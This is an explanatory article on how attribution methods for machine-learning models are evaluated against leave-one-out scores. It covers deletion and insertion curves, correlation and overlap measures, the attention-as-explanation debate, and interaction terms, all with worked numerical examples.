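# Do attribution methods that match leave-one-out on insertion and deletion tests measure the same thing?

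## Leave-one-out scores and the deletion and insertion tests

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input mattered to it. An attribution is a list of these scores, one per feature. A feature can be any unit a person chooses to score, such as a token (a word or a piece of a word), a pixel, a sentence, or a paragraph. The most direct method is leave-one-out (LOO), which scores a feature by removing only that feature, running the model again, and recording how much the output changes. Because LOO takes a new run for every feature, researchers have proposed many substitutes that need less computation. They often test a substitute by removing features in the order it ranks them and measuring how fast the output falls, without comparing the substitute directly with LOO.

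An attribution method can do well on a removal test even when its scores correlate weakly with leave-one-out scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports this for AttnLRP, a method that takes little compute, on a sentiment classifier. AttnLRP did slightly better than leave-one-out on the removal test (0.83 against 0.78, where higher is better), but its correlation with the leave-one-out scores was only 0.22. If the test measured closeness to leave-one-out, no method could beat leave-one-out on it. So the test measures something else, at least in part, and identifying what that is requires exact definitions of the test and of leave-one-out.

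### What it means to remove a feature

Let N be the set of an input's features, numbered from 1 to n. For any subset S of N, let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in S are present. Then v(N) is the ordinary output, and v(∅) is the output with no features present. This notation comes from cooperative game theory, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) also use it in their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

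The output has to be a single number. For a classifier, it is usually the probability of one class or that class's logit, the raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The class stays the same throughout, even if removing features makes the model predict a different one.

v(S) is awkward to define because most models have no natural way to represent a missing feature. An image classifier, for example, expects a value at every pixel, so someone has to choose what replaces a removed one. This choice is the removal rule. For text, Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, delete the word from the sentence. They list the common alternatives, which are to replace the word with an unknown-word symbol or a mask symbol, or to replace its numerical representation with a vector of zeros. You et al. keep the sentence intact and hide the token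 with the attention mask, a setting that stops the model from reading a given position.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways of replacing pixels and a drawback of each. Replacing a pixel with the dataset average does almost nothing if the pixel was already near that average. Random values destroy the information more thoroughly, but both random and constant values can add sharp artificial patterns absent from the training data, and the model may then produce arbitrary outputs. Blurring, which replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbours, mostly avoids these patterns but may leave the information in place.

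Sarpong and Commey sort the options into three more abstract kinds: fill the gap with a single fixed reference value, average the output over many reference values, or average it over the values that the missing features would plausibly take given the ones still present. The last two agree when the features are statistically independent, but words in a sentence and pixels in a photograph are not. Each rule gives a different function v, so everything defined below depends on the choice.

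### The leave-one-out score

The leave-one-out score of feature i is

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i).

A positive score means that removing the feature, with all the others present, lowered the output, and a negative score means that removing it raised the output. This score is sometimes called occlusion, particularly for images, where the feature is often a square patch instead of a pixel.

In a made-up example, a classifier outputs the probability that a review is positive. It gives 0.95 for "a truly wonderful film", 0.60 without "wonderful", 0.90 without "truly", 0.92 without "film" and 0.94 without "a". The leave-one-out scores are therefore 0.35 for "wonderful", 0.05 for "truly", 0.03 for "film" and 0.01 for "a".

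Computing leave-one-out scores for one prediction takes one run of the model on the full input and one more for each feature. That makes five runs for this review and 50,177 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels scored pixel by pixel. An advantage is that the scores depend only on which outputs the model gives for which inputs, so two networks that compute the same function through different internal steps get identical scores. This property is called implementation invariance, and You et al. treat it as one of the reasons to use leave-one-out as a reference.

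### Building the two curves

The deletion and insertion tests use only the order in which an attribution ranks the features. Suppose the attribution ranks the words as leave-one-out does: "wonderful", "truly", "film", "a". To get the deletion curve, we remove the words from the whole sentence in that order, recording the output each time. To get the insertion curve, we start with an empty input and put the words back in the same order, each in its original position.

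| Step | Deletion: words left | Output | Insertion: words present | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a truly wonderful film | 0.95 | (none) | 0.50 |
| 1 | a truly film | 0.60 | wonderful | 0.88 |
| 2 | a film | 0.55 | truly wonderful | 0.93 |
| 3 | a | 0.52 | truly wonderful film | 0.94 |
| 4 | (none) | 0.50 | a truly wonderful film | 0.95 |

The area under each curve is approximately the average of its points, which is 0.624 for the five deletion outputs and 0.840 for the five insertion outputs. A lower deletion area is better because, if the prediction depends on the top-ranked words, the output falls early and stays low as they are removed. A higher insertion area is better because a few top-ranked words should be enough to restore the output. Reversing the ranking of the four words would swap the two numbers, giving a deletion area of 0.840 and an insertion area of 0.624.

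The sizes of the scores have no effect on either area. Scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1 for the same words in the same order would produce the same table.

The deletion and insertion curves also include only some of the inputs that leave-one-out uses. Leave-one-out needs the model's output for every input with exactly one word missing, four of them here. The deletion curve includes one of these at step 1, where only "wonderful" is missing, and the insertion curve includes another at step 3, where only "a" is missing. Neither curve includes the other two ("a wonderful film" and "a truly wonderful"). With a hundred features, the curves would include two of the hundred leave-one-out inputs, and the rest of each curve would come from inputs with several features missing at once.

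In practice, people remove many pixels per step when images are large, to keep the number of runs down. They may also stop early. Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15% of the pixels, arguing that an image with most of its pixels masked looks so unlike the training data that the output stops being informative. They take this limit from *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015), which they credit with the deletion test.

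### MoRF, LeRF and the other variants

Scores computed from these curves have many names in the literature, and higher is better for some but worse for others. MoRF, for "most relevant first", is the deletion curve above. LeRF, for "least relevant first", removes the lowest-ranked features first. A good attribution keeps the LeRF curve high for as long as possible, because the features removed first should hardly matter.

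In the example, LeRF removes "a", then "film", then "truly", then "wonderful". The outputs are 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.88 and 0.50, which is the insertion column of the table read from bottom to top. The same reversal occurs for any model if both procedures use the same removal rule. After k steps of insertion, the k most relevant of the n features are present. After n − k steps of LeRF deletion, the n − k least relevant features are gone, leaving the same k. The model receives the same input in both cases and gives the same output, so the areas under the two complete curves are equal.

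Both conditions can fail in ordinary use. If insertion starts from a blurred image but deletion sets pixels to zero, the two tests use different functions v, and their curves no longer mirror each other. The curves also don't mirror each other if the tests stop early. At a limit of 15%, LeRF deletion covers inputs with at least 85% of the pixels present, while insertion covers inputs with at most 15% present, so they share no inputs.

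Gevaert and colleagues state that the insertion score and the LeRF deletion score are equal when the curves run to the end, but their formulas average over steps 1 to n and omit step 0. The insertion average therefore includes v(N) where the deletion average includes v(∅), and the scores differ by (v(N) − v(∅))/n. This difference is 0.45/4, or about 0.11, on the four-word review, but it is negligible on an image with fifty thousand pixels. Averaging over all n + 1 points, as in the table, makes the scores exactly equal.

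Other authors measure the area above the deletion curve instead of the area below it. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021), for instance, uses the area over the curve for MoRF and the area under it for LeRF, so that higher is better for both. The "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC, is the average drop from the original output as the most relevant features are removed. In the example it is 0.95 − 0.624 = 0.326. The label AOPC doesn't reliably indicate whether higher is better, though. You and colleagues also use it, but they mark lower as better for MoRF and higher as better for LeRF, so their numbers have to be read as areas under the curves.

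Language model researchers mostly use the terms comprehensiveness and sufficiency, from DeYoung and colleagues. Both were first defined for a single selected set of features R (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). Comprehensiveness is v(N) − v(N without R), the loss from removing the selected features, and higher is better. Sufficiency is v(N) − v(R), the loss from keeping only those features, and lower is better, despite its name. When R contains a single feature, comprehensiveness is that feature's leave-one-out score. If that feature is "wonderful", comprehensiveness is 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.07.

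Zhou and Shah average each quantity over the whole sequence, from no features selected to all of them. Averaged comprehensiveness is the area over the deletion curve, 0.326 in the example. Averaged sufficiency is the area between the insertion curve and the level of the original output, 0.95 − 0.840 = 0.110.

Authors who want a single number take a difference, usually written Δ. You et al. define it as LeRF minus MoRF, and Zhou and Shah define it as comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. Both comprehensiveness and sufficiency contain v(N), so subtracting them cancels it and leaves the insertion area minus the deletion area. By the mirror argument above, this equals LeRF minus MoRF if the curves are complete and share a removal rule.

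| Score, averaged over the full curve | Value in the example | Better direction |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF deletion area | 0.624 | lower |
| LeRF deletion area | 0.840 | higher |
| Insertion area, most relevant first | 0.840 | higher |
| Comprehensiveness (area over the MoRF curve) | 0.326 | higher |
| Sufficiency | 0.110 | lower |
| Δ | 0.216 | higher |

Δ is zero on average for a random ranking, whatever the model. With such a ranking, the features present after k insertions are a random set of size k, and so are the features left after n − k deletions, which makes the two areas equal on average. Zhou and Shah got a Δ of 0.006 from random rankings on a sentiment classifier, close to zero as expected.

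All these scores are supposed to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. But Shanklin and colleagues show that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so a single Δ may hide a gain on one and a loss on the other.

### The cheaper methods

Six methods recur in comparisons with leave-one-out. Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature, which is the rate at which the output changes as the value changes slightly. It needs only one backward pass through the network, but it reflects only the model's behaviour very close to the actual input, so an important feature can get a score near zero if the output is flat there. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input, such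 as an all-black image, to the actual input. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the difference between the feature's actual and baseline values. The scores add up to the model's output for the actual input minus its output for the baseline, and the averaging typically takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

A feature's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average change in v when that feature is added, with all the features added one at a time in a random order. An exact calculation needs v for all 2ⁿ subsets of n features, more than a million for 20 features, so practical versions such as KernelSHAP use a sample of subsets. LIME also removes random groups of features and records the outputs. It then fits a linear model to the results, with more weight on inputs closer to the original, and the linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

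Attention rollout applies only to transformers, in which each layer mixes information between tokens according to a matrix of attention weights. It multiplies these matrices across layers to estimate how much information from each input token reaches the final layer. It leaves out the other parts of the network that affect the output.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it backward one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it in proportion to their contributions. Samek and colleagues write its basic principle, conservation, as a requirement that the shares in every layer have the same total, so that the scores of the input features add up to the output. AttnLRP and CP-LRP are versions for transformers. AttnLRP passes part of the score back through the attention weights, while CP-LRP treats those weights as constants.

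## Ways of measuring agreement between two attributions

Someone who claims that a method approximates leave-one-out with less compute may mean that it gives the same scores, ranks the features in the same order, or finds the same top few features. We need the scores themselves to report that "wonderful" raised a probability by 0.35. A deletion or insertion curve depends only on the order. The top few words may be enough for a person glancing at a highlighted sentence. Equal scores guarantee an equal order, and an equal order guarantees the same top features, but the reverse is not true in either case, so each claim needs its own measure.

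A made-up input with five features shows how far the measures can differ. Suppose its leave-one-out scores are (10, 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7), and two cheap methods produce these attributions:

- A = (5, 4, 3, 2, 1)
- B = (10, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1)

A has the right order with the wrong spacing. B has nearly the right scores but reverses the four small features.

### Comparing the scores

The simplest measure is the average absolute difference from the leave-one-out scores, which is 2.32 for A and 0.16 for B. It is of little use when methods use different scales. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work, 24 of whom said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable.

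The Pearson correlation avoids the problem of scale. For attributions a and b with averages ā and b̄, it is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²].

Pearson's correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1. It equals 1 whenever we can turn one attribution into the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. If we added 100 to every leave-one-out score, every score would be wrong, but r between the new scores and the originals would still be 1. A high r is therefore evidence that the scores in two attributions have similar relative spacing. To claim that the scores are equal, we also need to check their scale and offset.

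You et al. mainly use Pearson correlation (r), after normalising each attribution so that its scores add up to one. If this means dividing by the total, it leaves r unchanged as long as the total is positive. But leave-one-out scores can have a negative total when most removals raise the output. Dividing one attribution by a negative total reverses the order of its features and flips the sign of r.

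The formula multiplies deviations from the average, so a single large score can dominate the result. In the example, the first feature accounts for 80% of the squared deviation in the leave-one-out scores, so r mostly depends on whether an attribution also scores that feature far above the rest. B does, and its r is 0.999 despite the four reversed features. A spaces its scores evenly, and its r is 0.73.

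The Pearson formula needs no special treatment for tied scores, but a constant attribution makes the denominator zero and leaves r undefined. Leave-one-out scores are nearly constant when an input is redundant. Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where removing any one of the three adjectives hardly matters because the other two remain. The correlation then depends on tiny differences between scores near zero. If the scores are exactly constant, researchers have to drop the example or assign it a correlation, and that choice affects the average. For instance, if r is undefined for a fifth of the examples and averages 0.5 over the rest, counting the undefined values as zero lowers the average to 0.4.

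Cosine similarity is computed like Pearson correlation but without subtracting the averages, which makes it misleading for scores that are never negative. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) compares attention weights with two other attribution methods on 10,000 images. For most images, the cosine similarity was above 0.7 while the Kendall rank correlation, defined below, was about 0.05. Two long lists of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so a value above 0.7 need not indicate agreement.

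### Comparing the order

Spearman correlation, ρ, is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks. For B, the differences are 0, 3, 1, 1 and 3, their squares add up to 20, and ρ is exactly 0.

Kendall correlation looks at pairs of features instead. If C pairs have the same order in both attributions and D pairs have opposite orders, then

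τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

A's Spearman and Kendall correlations are both 1. B correctly orders the four pairs that include the first feature and reverses the other six, so its Kendall correlation is τ = (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.34 means 67% of the pairs agree.

Neither measure depends on the spacing of the scores. Swapping features with scores of 10 and 1 changes each measure as much as swapping features with scores of 0.8 and 0.7, if each pair is adjacent in the ranking. This matters a great deal for long inputs, where most features may hardly affect the output. Suppose 5 of 100 features matter, and an attribution ranks those five perfectly and the other 95 at random. About 90% of all pairs lie within those 95 features, so the expected τ is only 0.10, and the expected ρ is 0.14.

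The usual way to handle ties in Spearman's correlation is to give tied features the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy, as Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) do in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*. For Kendall's correlation, a variant called τ-b shrinks the denominator to account for tied pairs. Without that correction, two identical attributions that contain ties score below 1. Exact ties are common in some settings. For example, in an image of a white digit on a black background, setting a background pixel to zero changes nothing, so every background pixel has a leave-one-out score of exactly zero. If all the features tie, both correlations are undefined.

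A ranking can also use either signed scores or absolute values. Schwarzschild and colleagues show two attributions with a Spearman correlation of 1.00 and a Pearson correlation of −0.83. This is possible only because they rank by absolute value, since two lists in the same signed order cannot have a negative Pearson correlation. The signed order is the relevant one for comparisons with a deletion curve, because a feature with a leave-one-out score of −5 would come near the top of an absolute ranking even though removing it raises the output.

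### Comparing the top few features

Top-k overlap is the number of features that appear among the top k of both attributions, divided by k. The order within the top k doesn't matter, nor does the order below it. B's overlap with leave-one-out is 1 for k = 1, but 0.5 for k = 2 and 0.33 for k = 3. Two unrelated rankings of n features have an expected overlap of k/n, so with k = 3, an overlap of 0.67 is close to chance for n = 5 but far above it for n = 500. When features tie at the boundary, the choice of which to include in the top k is arbitrary, so the overlap for a constant attribution reflects only how the software breaks ties.

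Average precision comes from research on search engines. We label the top m features by leave-one-out score as relevant, then go down the other attribution's ranking and, at each relevant feature, record the share of features so far that are relevant. Average precision is the mean of these m shares. With m = 2, B ranks the relevant features first and fifth, so the shares are 1 and 2/5 and the average precision is 0.7. The score is lower when relevant features appear later in the ranking, which suits inputs such as long contexts where a few passages matter among many. The leave-one-out scores only determine which features are relevant, so the gaps between them and the order within the relevant group have no effect. Ties at the cut-off cause the same problem as in top-k overlap.

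| Measure against leave-one-out | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute difference | 2.32 | 0.16 |
| Pearson | 0.73 | 0.999 |
| Spearman | 1 | 0 |
| Kendall | 1 | −0.2 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average precision, top two relevant | 1 | 0.7 |

### The same example on a deletion curve

Suppose the model is additive and these leave-one-out scores are its features' contributions, so the output is 13.4 on the full input and 0 on the empty one. The table gives the output as we remove features in each ranking's order, omitting the empty input.

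| Features removed | LOO or A | B | Average random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 10.72 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.04 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 5.36 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.68 |
| Deletion area | 4.28 | 4.48 | 8.04 |

A matches leave-one-out exactly. B has zero Spearman correlation with leave-one-out, yet it achieves 95% of leave-one-out's improvement over a random order.

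In an additive model, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes only one point of the curve, by the difference between their contributions. A ranking's deletion area therefore exceeds that of the best ranking by the sum of these differences over all pairs in the wrong order, divided by the number of points. B has six such pairs, and their differences add up to 1.0. Dividing by the five points gives the gap of 0.20 in the table. Kendall correlation counts the same six pairs but weights them equally.

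So even if the features don't interact, a method can do about as well as leave-one-out on the curve but correlate poorly with it. This can also happen with Pearson correlation, for a different reason. If one of 100 features has nearly all of the leave-one-out score, and an attribution puts all 100 in exactly the right order but with evenly spaced scores, its deletion area is perfect but its r is about 0.17. A low r, like the average of 0.22 that You and colleagues found for AttnLRP, therefore doesn't by itself show that the order is wrong.

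### Leave-one-out correlation under other names

Several papers compute a correlation with leave-one-out and call it a test of faithfulness. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) removes features, records the drop in the probability of the predicted class, and correlates the drops with the attribution's scores. The paper uses this test to compare LIME and SHAP with its own model, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Removing a feature from that model means setting its coefficient to zero, which avoids having to choose a replacement value. But the coefficients are also the model's explanation, so the test suits it unusually well. Zhou and Shah include a rank correlation with single removals among their metrics, and leave-one-out naturally gets the maximum of 1.0 on it.

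In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) measure agreement with leave-one-out using a score they call "monotonicity". Their classifier recognises 15 kinds of disturbance in voltage signals, and each feature is a window of 64 consecutive readings. Monotonicity is the Spearman correlation between each window's relevance and the drop in probability when they blank out that window alone. They report it alongside the insertion and deletion scores for 300 signals.

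| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.294 | 0.450 | 0.220 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.451 | 0.052 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.338 | 0.457 | 0.025 |

LIME scores within 0.001 of occlusion on both the insertion and deletion curves, but its correlation with the single-window drops is about a quarter of occlusion's. Someone choosing a substitute for occlusion by the curves alone would conclude that LIME is as good.

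The 0.220 for occlusion itself is strange, since the drops from single windows would correlate perfectly with themselves. But Chen and colleagues use overlapping windows that start every 8 readings, and they give each reading the average drop over all the windows that cover it. They also take absolute values before evaluating the maps. Either step could lower the correlation. LIME's 0.052 is therefore better compared with 0.220 than with 1, and its shortfall probably shouldn't all be attributed to LIME.

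### The dispute over rank correlation

The argument over which measure to use began in a debate about attention. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the common practice of using a model's attention weights to judge which words mattered. They trained bidirectional recurrent networks (BiLSTMs) on tasks such as sentiment classification, diagnosis from medical records and question answering. For each test example, they computed the Kendall correlation of the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores. They measured the effect of removing a word by total variation distance, which in a two-class model is the absolute change in probability. A word that supports the prediction therefore gets the same score as a word that opposes it equally.

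The average correlation between attention and leave-one-out ranged from 0.05, for one class of newsgroup posts, to 0.44, for classes including one of diabetes records. The correlation between gradients and leave-one-out was higher, by more than 0.2 on average. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and leave-one-out rose by about 0.375. Jain and Wallace concluded that attention weights in recurrent networks often fail as explanations.

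They also admitted that the many irrelevant words in a text may add noise to τ. They replied that noise should lower every comparison equally, yet gradients and leave-one-out agreed much better with each other than attention did with either. This is a reasonable argument for ranking attention below gradients as a stand-in for leave-one-out. But an average of 0.3 is still hard to interpret, because a method that found the important words perfectly and shuffled the rest could score lower.

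Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, questioned the whole approach. They repeated the comparison with five newer attribution methods, on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer, using 500 examples from each of five datasets and three training runs per model. Two of the methods come in families. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline input and passes the differences back to the features, and Deep-SHAP uses it to approximate Shapley values. Grad-SHAP approximates Shapley values with integrated gradients. These are some of the average Kendall correlations on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews:

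| Pair of methods | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.05 |

On the transformer, even two approximations of the same Shapley values barely correlated. Neely and colleagues argue that if established methods don't agree with each other, it makes no sense to demand that attention agree with them. Agreement is evidence of validity, they argue, only if a single ideal ranking exists, which they doubt. For one sentence they show, the average correlation across all methods was 0.01, although nearly every method highlighted the word "technically". They recommend that researchers stop judging attention by rank correlation, try several methods, and ask people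 whether the explanations fit human intuition.

Their argument that agreement doesn't prove validity is strong, but it doesn't apply to a claim that a method approximates leave-one-out. The reference in such a claim is leave-one-out, so we can test it without believing that leave-one-out is the ideal explanation. The "technically" sentence is more relevant here because it shows that τ can be close to zero even when the top of the ranking largely agrees. Asking people tests whether an explanation is convincing, but a convincing explanation can still be wrong about the model.

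Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, interpreted the same low numbers differently and proposed replacing Kendall correlation with Pearson. In their toy example, two methods give "great" by far the highest score in "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" but rank the other six words in opposite orders. The Kendall correlation is −0.43 and the Pearson correlation is 0.99, just as with attribution B above. They also computed both measures for pairs of methods on four datasets, over whole test sets and five training runs, and found that Pearson was consistently higher. They took this as a sign that trivial differences in rank had been lowering the Kendall correlation.

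The toy example is sound, but the higher numbers are weak evidence because Pearson's r and Kendall's τ have different scales. For two normally distributed variables, τ = (2/π) arcsin r, which is smaller than r whenever r is between 0 and 1. The table applies this conversion to Jukić and colleagues' BiLSTM results for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients.

| Dataset | Pearson | Kendall expected from Pearson | Kendall observed |
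|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective film snippets | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| SST-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Attribution scores are usually not normally distributed, so the conversion is only a rough guide. Still, it accounts for nearly the whole gap on the two datasets of short texts. Kendall is clearly lower than expected on the much longer IMDB reviews, where a long tail of irrelevant words should affect it most. Neely and colleagues mention that Pearson and Spearman gave similar results to Kendall, so noise in the tail can't be the whole explanation for low agreement.

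Some of the disagreement between methods seems to come from the model. Jukić and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty that keeps the internal representations of different words from becoming too similar. On a dataset of questions, the penalty raised the BiLSTM's average Kendall correlation between methods from 0.37 to 0.77 and the Pearson correlation from 0.52 to 0.98. Agreement measured on one model may therefore be a poor predictor of how well the same methods agree on another.

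### Six measures from practice, and later work

Krishna and colleagues based their measures on what data scientists counted as disagreement. Of the 25 they interviewed, 21 mentioned different top features, 19 different signs, 18 a different order among the top features, and 16 a different relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. The table below lists the six resulting measures. The last column is not from their paper. It uses simple probability to give the expected value of each measure for unrelated rankings with random signs.

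| Measure | What it counts | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both attributions have in common | k/n |
| Rank agreement | Share that both also place at the same rank | 1/n |
| Sign agreement | Share in common with the same sign | k/2n |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same rank and sign | 1/2n |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over a chosen set of features | 0 |
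| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same relative order | 1/2 |

Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to six attribution methods, which did not include leave-one-out. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures. Chance explains at least part of this. Because COMPAS has only seven features and k was 5, any two attributions share at least three of their top five features, and unrelated ones share 71% on average.

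With k = 11 on news articles (about a quarter of the average text), rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. That is low, but unrelated rankings would give about 0.02.

The choice of feature may matter as much as the choice of measure. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 when the features were large patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when the features were single pixels. The two comparisons used different methods as well as different features, so we can't tell which difference caused the drop.

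Researchers have not settled on one measure. Schwarzschild et al. combined Pearson and Spearman correlations in a training objective that rewards a model when two attribution methods agree on it, because either correlation can be low while the other is high. You et al. chose Pearson in 2025, and Chen et al. chose Spearman in 2026.

Faithfulness metrics in general also disagree. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes choosing among them by "diagnosticity", the probability that a metric scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. Measuring this requires pairs of explanations where we already have good reason to think one is more faithful. *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods for models that read documents, correlates the rankings that different faithfulness metrics give the methods. One metric correlated moderately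 with others, at about 0.5 to 0.65, while two had no correlation with any other.

### What an average correlation hides

Most of the correlations above are averages over examples. An average of 0.22 could come from a correlation of 0.22 on every example, from perfect agreement on 22% of the examples and no correlation on the rest, or from perfect agreement on 61% and perfectly reversed scores on 39%. A user who needs a substitute for leave-one-out on a particular input would treat these cases very differently.

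Jain and Wallace report an average correlation between attention and leave-one-out of 0.30 (standard deviation 0.07) on negative IMDB reviews and 0.29 (standard deviation 0.19) on one class of tweets about drug side effects. If the correlations are roughly normally distributed, nearly all of the reviews have correlations between 0.16 and 0.44, while about one tweet in sixteen has a negative correlation.

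Much of this difference probably comes from input length. For two unrelated rankings of n features, the standard deviation of τ is √[2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1))]. This is about 0.16 for a tweet of 20 words and 0.05 for a review of 179 words, the average lengths in the two datasets. Correlations on short inputs are noisy even if the method is equally good on all of them.

The same formula explains why the share of significant examples in their tests depends mostly on text length. On SST, where sentences average 19 words, a correlation has to exceed about 0.33 to be statistically significant. The average correlations were 0.33 and 0.34, and 47% of the examples were significant. On IMDB, where the texts are longer, the threshold is about 0.10, and 98% to 99% were significant even though the average correlations were slightly lower.

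Some of the spread reflects real differences between examples, though. Jukić and colleagues sorted examples by how the model had learned them during training, and found that attribution methods agreed less on easy examples than on ambiguous ones. A dataset's average agreement therefore depends on its mix of the two. In the COMPAS experiment, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants, which an average for each pair would not show.

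## What each score measures when features interact

In an additive model, removing a feature changes the output by the same amount whichever other features are present. Leave-one-out and both curves then depend on the same list of contributions, one per feature. Most models are not additive. For example, the word "bad" lowers a review's score in most sentences but can raise it after "not". In these models, a feature's effect depends on which other features are present, and leave-one-out, deletion and insertion measure it with different sets of features present.

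### Splitting the output into interaction terms

Suppose a classifier outputs the probability that a review is positive. It gives 0.5 for an empty review, 0.4 for "not", 0.1 for "bad" and 0.7 for "not bad". On its own, "not" lowers the output by 0.1 and "bad" lowers it by 0.4. If the words didn't interact, "not bad" would get 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0. It gets 0.7 instead, and the difference of 0.7 is the pair's interaction term.

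The same idea works for any number of features. We give every set of features T a term m(T), chosen so that the output on a set S is the sum of the terms of all the sets inside S:

v(S) = Σ m(T), over all T inside S.

The empty set's term is v(∅), and a single feature's term is v({i}) − v(∅). For a pair,

m({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅),

and in general, with |S| for the number of features in S,

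m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), over all T inside S.

The four terms for "not bad" are 0.5 for the empty set, −0.1 for "not", −0.4 for "bad" and 0.7 for the pair. The formula for these terms is called the Möbius transform. Game theorists call m(T) the Harsanyi dividend of T, the part of a group's payoff that its smaller groups don't account for. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, cite a 1964 result that no other choice of terms gives the right v(S) for every S.

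Features interact when one feature's contribution depends on another's value, so a curved response to a single feature is not an interaction. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023), in *The Weighted Möbius Score*, give the example of a polynomial that contains x₁, x₂, their squares and the product x₁x₂. If removing a feature sets it to zero, the squares belong to the single features' terms, and only the product creates an interaction term. An additive model can therefore have any curved response to each feature and still have no interactions.

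The removal rule can also create interactions, even in a linear model. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and both equal 1 on this input. If we replace a missing feature with 0, then v({1}) = v({2}) = 1 and v(N) = 2, so there is no interaction. If we instead replace it with its expected value given the other feature, v({1}) and v({2}) are both 1.8, and the pair's interaction term is 2 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −1.6. Each leave-one-out score falls from 1 to 0.2. This effect disappears when the features are independent. Fumagalli and colleagues derive the general formula for it. Whether v is additive therefore depends on the removal rule as well as the network.

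An input with n features has 2ⁿ terms, so nobody calculates all of them for a long text. We use them here only to show which parts of a model's behaviour contribute to each score.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The full output v(N) is the sum of all the terms. If we remove feature i, the terms of the sets that contain i disappear and the rest stay. The difference is

LOO(i) = Σ m(T), over all T containing i.

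The leave-one-out score for "bad" is −0.4 + 0.7 = 0.3, which matches the direct calculation of 0.7 − 0.4. The score is positive even though "bad" lowers the output on its own. The leave-one-out score for "not" is 0.6.

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld note that in causal mediation analysis, which studies how a cause acts through intermediate variables, this sum is called the total indirect effect, and m({i}) alone is called the pure indirect effect. Comparing the two is a quick check for interactions, because m({i}) needs only one extra run per feature and one run on the empty input. In the four-word review from the first section, "wonderful" alone raised the output from 0.50 to 0.88, a gain of 0.38. Its leave-one-out score was 0.35, so its interaction terms add up to −0.03. If they added up to zero, there could still be interactions, because positive and negative terms can cancel.

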